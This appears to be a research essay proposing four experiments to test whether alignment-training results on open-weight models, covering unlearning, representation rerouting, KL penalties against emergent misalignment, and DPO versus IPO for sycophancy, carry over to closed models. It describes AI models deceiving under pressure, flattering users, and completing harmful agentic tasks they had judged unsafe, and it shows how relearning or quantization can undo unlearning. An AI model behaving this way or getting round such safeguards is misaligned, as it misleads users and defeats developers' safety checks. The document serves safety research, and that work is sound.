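Grants for open-weight research would be enough if its results carried over to closed models. The four experiments below could show whether they do. The designs are new proposals, but two of the questions, how robustness changes with model size and when the effects of narrow training spread, come from Thinking Machines' list of grant topics.

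### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers can train open-weight models with any loss function, and others can repeat the experiment years later. The objection that these models are too small is also weaker than it used to be, because Tinker now offers models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Some training methods keep working on larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to devise training methods for open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method targeted one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but those models had at most about 33 billion weights.

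Other effects change a lot with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the compute when individual tokens were filtered, and about 1/30 when whole documents were. Both methods became more effective as models grew, so tests on only the smallest models would have underestimated them.

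Earlier training matters too, and developers of closed models publish little about it. Studying emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues found they could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions beforehand. Two models of the same size may therefore respond differently to the same loss.

The disagreement is about whether results on open-weight models predict results on closed ones. To test this, researchers could run an experiment on several open-weight models, publish a forecast for a closed model with a margin of error, and then check it with a few runs on the closed model. If such forecasts were accurate for several loss functions, most of this research could be done on open-weight models. A developer deciding whether a particular model has unlearned something dangerous would still have to test that model.

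### What a developer's own experiment tested

Chen took part in a fellowship run by Anthropic, and Kirchner works there, so the team could also experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training related to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

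The agent could create training data but not change the training method. Chen and colleagues give speed and cost, not security, as the reason. The experiment shows that a small dataset can improve a closed model's behaviour on the ten failures, but not whether another loss would have worked better on the same data.

Unlike outsiders, the team also had a version of the model from before most of its alignment training, which makes it easier to separate the effect of an experiment from that of earlier safety work.

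### Hidden training and existing safeguards

Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a deployed model can hide what it can do. If a closed model knows the answers to 80 out of 100 hazardous questions but a filter blocks 50 of the correct answers, the model scores 30, and an outsider might conclude that the developer had removed most of the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues also warn that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too little data for reliable statistics.

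Researchers should therefore run these tests with the provider's filters switched off, or at least get a record of every blocked answer. For multiple-choice questions, they can compare the log-probabilities of the options, which avoids filters on finished text. Seeing the model's reasoning also helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

Filters can't account for everything, because the developer may have removed hazardous text before pretraining or trained the model to refuse. Each experiment below therefore compares copies of the same model trained in different ways. The copies share the same earlier history, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. It can still affect the size of the difference, so the result might not apply to another company's model.

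The provider must also keep the model fixed. If it updates the model during an experiment, the later runs can't be compared with the earlier ones.

### The four designs

| Hypothesis | Loss | Least access needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning costs more capable models less general ability, but they don't relearn more slowly | NPO with a retain term | Log-probabilities, signed token weights, further training of the unlearned model | The cost stays the same or grows with capability, or more capable models relearn more slowly |
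| RR still blocks harmful actions when a model reasons at length and uses tools | RR | Gradients on each token's activations at two layers, or RR as a built-in method, plus the model's full reasoning | The model completes harmful tasks nearly as often as without RR |
| A KL penalty keeps narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour | Cross-entropy plus a KL penalty on unrelated prompts | Log-probabilities, signed token weights, fresh samples at each step | Broad misbehaviour persists at every penalty weight that still allows the narrow task to be learned |
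| DPO makes a model more sycophantic than IPO does on the same data | DPO and IPO | Log-probabilities, signed token weights, samples | The 95 percent interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero |

### Unlearning as models grow

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) say they know of no earlier systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on TOFU's invented authors, then made the models forget 10 percent of those authors.

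Larger models memorized more. The overlap between their answers and the correct ones grew as model size to the power of 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for paraphrased ones, or by factors of about 2.0 and 1.3 over a 14-fold increase in size. After unlearning, the overlap was similar at every size, but larger models had higher utility.

A larger model normally starts with higher utility, so it can lose just as much as a smaller one during unlearning and still finish ahead. A higher final score therefore doesn't show that unlearning reduces utility less in large models. The new experiment would measure each model's drop from its own starting score.

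It would also have to compare the models at the same degree of forgetting. Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method, MASC, has a stopping rule that could help. For each token in the forget set, it compares the token's logit with those of the k most likely alternatives:

margin = z(target) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The margin is zero when the target is as likely as the alternatives combined. On TOFU, with k set to 10, MASC counts a target token as dominant if it has more than 70 percent of the combined probability of the target and its alternatives. Training stops when fewer than 47.5 percent of the tokens in a small sample of the forget set are dominant. MASC took 88 seconds on TOFU, while the other methods took 305 to 983 seconds.

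A service could run the forget term if it returns log-probabilities, which give the same margin as logits, and lists the most likely alternatives. The same stopping rule doesn't work for SimNPO, which hardly changed the share of dominant tokens. For a comparison using NPO, researchers could instead stop when every model scores 30 percent on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten facts, just above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

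The experiment needs at least three models from one developer. Developers usually keep model sizes secret, so outsiders could plot the results against a measure of capability instead, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 5 at 156 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 158 on that index. That difference is too small to reveal a trend, so the series would also need much weaker models.

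To test relearning, researchers could use Deeb and Roger's method of fine-tuning a model on some unlearned facts and testing it on others. They would measure how many training examples the model needs to regain half the accuracy it lost. A second set of invented facts allows a stricter control, because researchers can train another copy of the same model without them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures, so relearning experiments also need control texts with the same sentence patterns as the forgotten texts but unrelated content. These controls would help separate the effect of familiar syntax from that of related facts.

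Numerical precision can also change the result. Providers can save memory by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits). Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the effect of quantization on the books in the MUSE benchmark.

| Model | Score for reproducing the books, full precision | Same score with 4-bit weights | Score on knowledge it should keep, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 94.0 | 69.1 |
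| Trained without the forget set | 14.5 | 14.0 | 68.7 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 0.0 | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 60.8 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.3 |

Quantization undid most of SimNPO's unlearning without any further training. An outsider who trains a closed model at one precision and tests it at another could mistake the effect of the change in precision for a property of large models. The provider should disclose the precision used for training and testing, or keep it the same.

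### Rerouting in long reasoning and tool use

Zou and colleagues tested RR on function calls by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Reasoning models may fail in other ways. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that these models often recognize a risk but still give unsafe answers because of later steps in their reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that writing out the reasoning suppresses a model's existing safety behaviour, and trains the model to make its safety decision before reasoning.

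In principle, RR could stop a model that has already begun to reason towards a harmful action. But long reasoning puts a lot of text before the action, and earlier text weakened circuit breakers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

The experiment would compare three copies of one reasoning model: one without representation rerouting (RR), one trained with RR on short harmful answers, and one trained with RR on complete harmful transcripts that include reasoning and tool calls. A fourth copy, trained to refuse the same requests with ordinary cross-entropy, would show whether any benefit comes from the loss or from the extra data.

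*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) argues that a model's safety judgements do not control what it does as an agent. Researchers should therefore run the model's tools in an isolated environment and count every harmful task it completes, including any it called unsafe. For example, they could use 300 harmful tasks, split equally among tasks needing about 5, 20 and 50 steps, and match each with a harmless task of similar length.

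The harmless tasks matter because false alarms add up. If RR wrongly interrupts 1 percent of steps, independently of one another, a model will finish 95 percent of 5-step tasks but only 61 percent of 50-step tasks. A method that seems to have almost no side effects in a chat could make an agent much less useful.

The test tasks should also include subjects missing from the training data. *REACT* (2026), which intervenes on a model's representations while it reasons, warns that the gate controlling its intervention may behave differently in a new domain or with different users. Only one person checked its safety results by hand, so in the new experiment at least two people should independently label a sample of transcripts.

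### A KL penalty against broad misbehaviour

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the examples used to train the model on the narrow task. The proposed experiment would instead apply it to the model's newly generated answers to unrelated prompts, so that the penalty interferes less with learning that task.

The most important comparison is between a KL penalty and mixing the original model's answers into the training data, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning services already allow. If the KL penalty does no better when both models have learned the narrow task equally well, researchers don't need a custom loss for this purpose.

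As another control, experimenters should train the model on correct answers to the same questions. Kaczér and colleagues found that training even on correct code answers raised the 7B model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08 to 1.3 percent and its rate of incoherent answers from 1.1 to 10.7 percent. Some of the change after training on insecure code may therefore come from fine-tuning on code in general.

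*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and also reports general ability, coherence and refusals. It cites earlier work in which using another judge or threshold to score the same answers substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their answers with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of the defences didn't. Scoring answers with two judges would be enough to check whether the results depend on the judge.

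The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. The 24 questions Kaczér and colleagues used are eight questions in three formats each. If answers to the same question tend to be similar, asking for more of them adds little information. The effective number of answers is about:

n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.1, 1,200 answers to eight questions give only as much precision as about 75 independent answers. The same number spread over 200 questions gives as much as 800, so the experiment should use 200 questions with six answers each.

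Response lengths must also match across the training sets. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, so researchers can't simply look at activations to check whether a surprising score is real.

After the main test, the researchers should briefly continue training the model on the narrow data without the penalty, to see whether the broad misbehaviour returns as it did in open-weight models. If it does, the penalty works only while a provider keeps applying it.

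### Preference losses and sycophancy, specified in full

The last experiment is the easiest to propose to a developer, because it needs no hazardous text or activations. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the loss or the data, the choice of loss mattered more. But this was a single run, and their agents rarely varied the loss much for any one failure. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used preference training, mostly DPO.

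People may sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a preference dataset can contain a small share of pairs that reward agreeing with a mistake. These pairs all reward the same simple habit, so a model may learn it quickly.

On such easy pairs, with β at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, while DPO is still widening the margin at 20, where its gradient weight is about a quarter of its initial value. DPO should therefore make the model more sycophantic than IPO does, even when both losses have moved the model equally far from its starting point.

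| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Training data | 5,000 pairs, including 500 in which the preferred answer agrees with a user's factual mistake |
| Main comparison | DPO against IPO |
| Further losses | KTO, SimPO, and cross-entropy on the preferred answers as a control |
| Runs | 10 for each loss, with the data in a different random order each time, 50 in total |
| Point of comparison | The first saved version of each model that reaches a fixed KL divergence from the starting model, estimated from 1,000 fresh answers |
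| Sycophancy test | 2,000 multiple-choice questions that the starting model answers correctly, asked with and without a user's mistaken opinion |
| Honesty test | 1,000 questions that ask for the model's belief, first neutrally and then with an incentive to misstate it |
| General ability | 2,000 questions unrelated to the training data |

An answer counts as sycophantic if the model answers correctly when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion but incorrectly when the opinion is included. Asking both versions after training shows whether a wrong answer comes from giving in to the user or from forgetting the fact. The honesty test follows Chen and colleagues, who define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false.

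The number of questions limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. For a score near 50 percent on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two models that answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If the models get different results on 20 percent of the questions and have similar overall scores, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 points.

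Training the same model again can also change its score. Suppose repeated runs with one loss have a standard deviation of 2 points, which a pilot study would need to check. The table uses a normal approximation to compare a smaller design with the proposed one.

| | 1,000 questions, 5 runs per loss | 2,000 questions, 10 runs per loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from questions (points) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
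| Standard error from training runs (points) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Combined standard error (points) | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 95 percent interval (points) | ±3.7 | ±2.6 |
| Chance of detecting a true 5-point difference | 75% | 96% |
| Chance of ruling out a 5-point difference when there is none | 50% | 92% |

The smaller design would often detect a real effect, but if there were none, it would fail to refute the hypothesis half the time. The larger design can produce a clear result whether or not the effect exists.

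General ability also needs careful measurement. Chen and colleagues reject a training method only if the 95 percent interval for the trained model's score on an ability test lies entirely below the original model's interval. On a 1,000-question test where models score near 50 percent, a model could lose about 6 points and still pass. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would reveal smaller losses.

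The researchers should choose the main comparison and the KL level before seeing any results from the closed model. Chen and colleagues' agents describe each method before training, and the system locks the description so that they can't change it afterwards. The same practice would suit this experiment, but it wouldn't remove the bias from picking the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes their best scores too high, since each is the best of about 150 attempts.

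If each prompt has 100 tokens and each answer 300, one pass through the data processes 4 million tokens, and all 50 runs process 200 million. Outsiders could use a pilot on an open-weight model to choose the learning rates and the KL level, and to forecast the closed model's results. They could already train the DPO models on Gemini with Google's preference tuning, but the IPO models would need a service that accepts new signed weights at every step. Measuring the KL divergence for either loss would require log-probabilities from both the trained model and the original.
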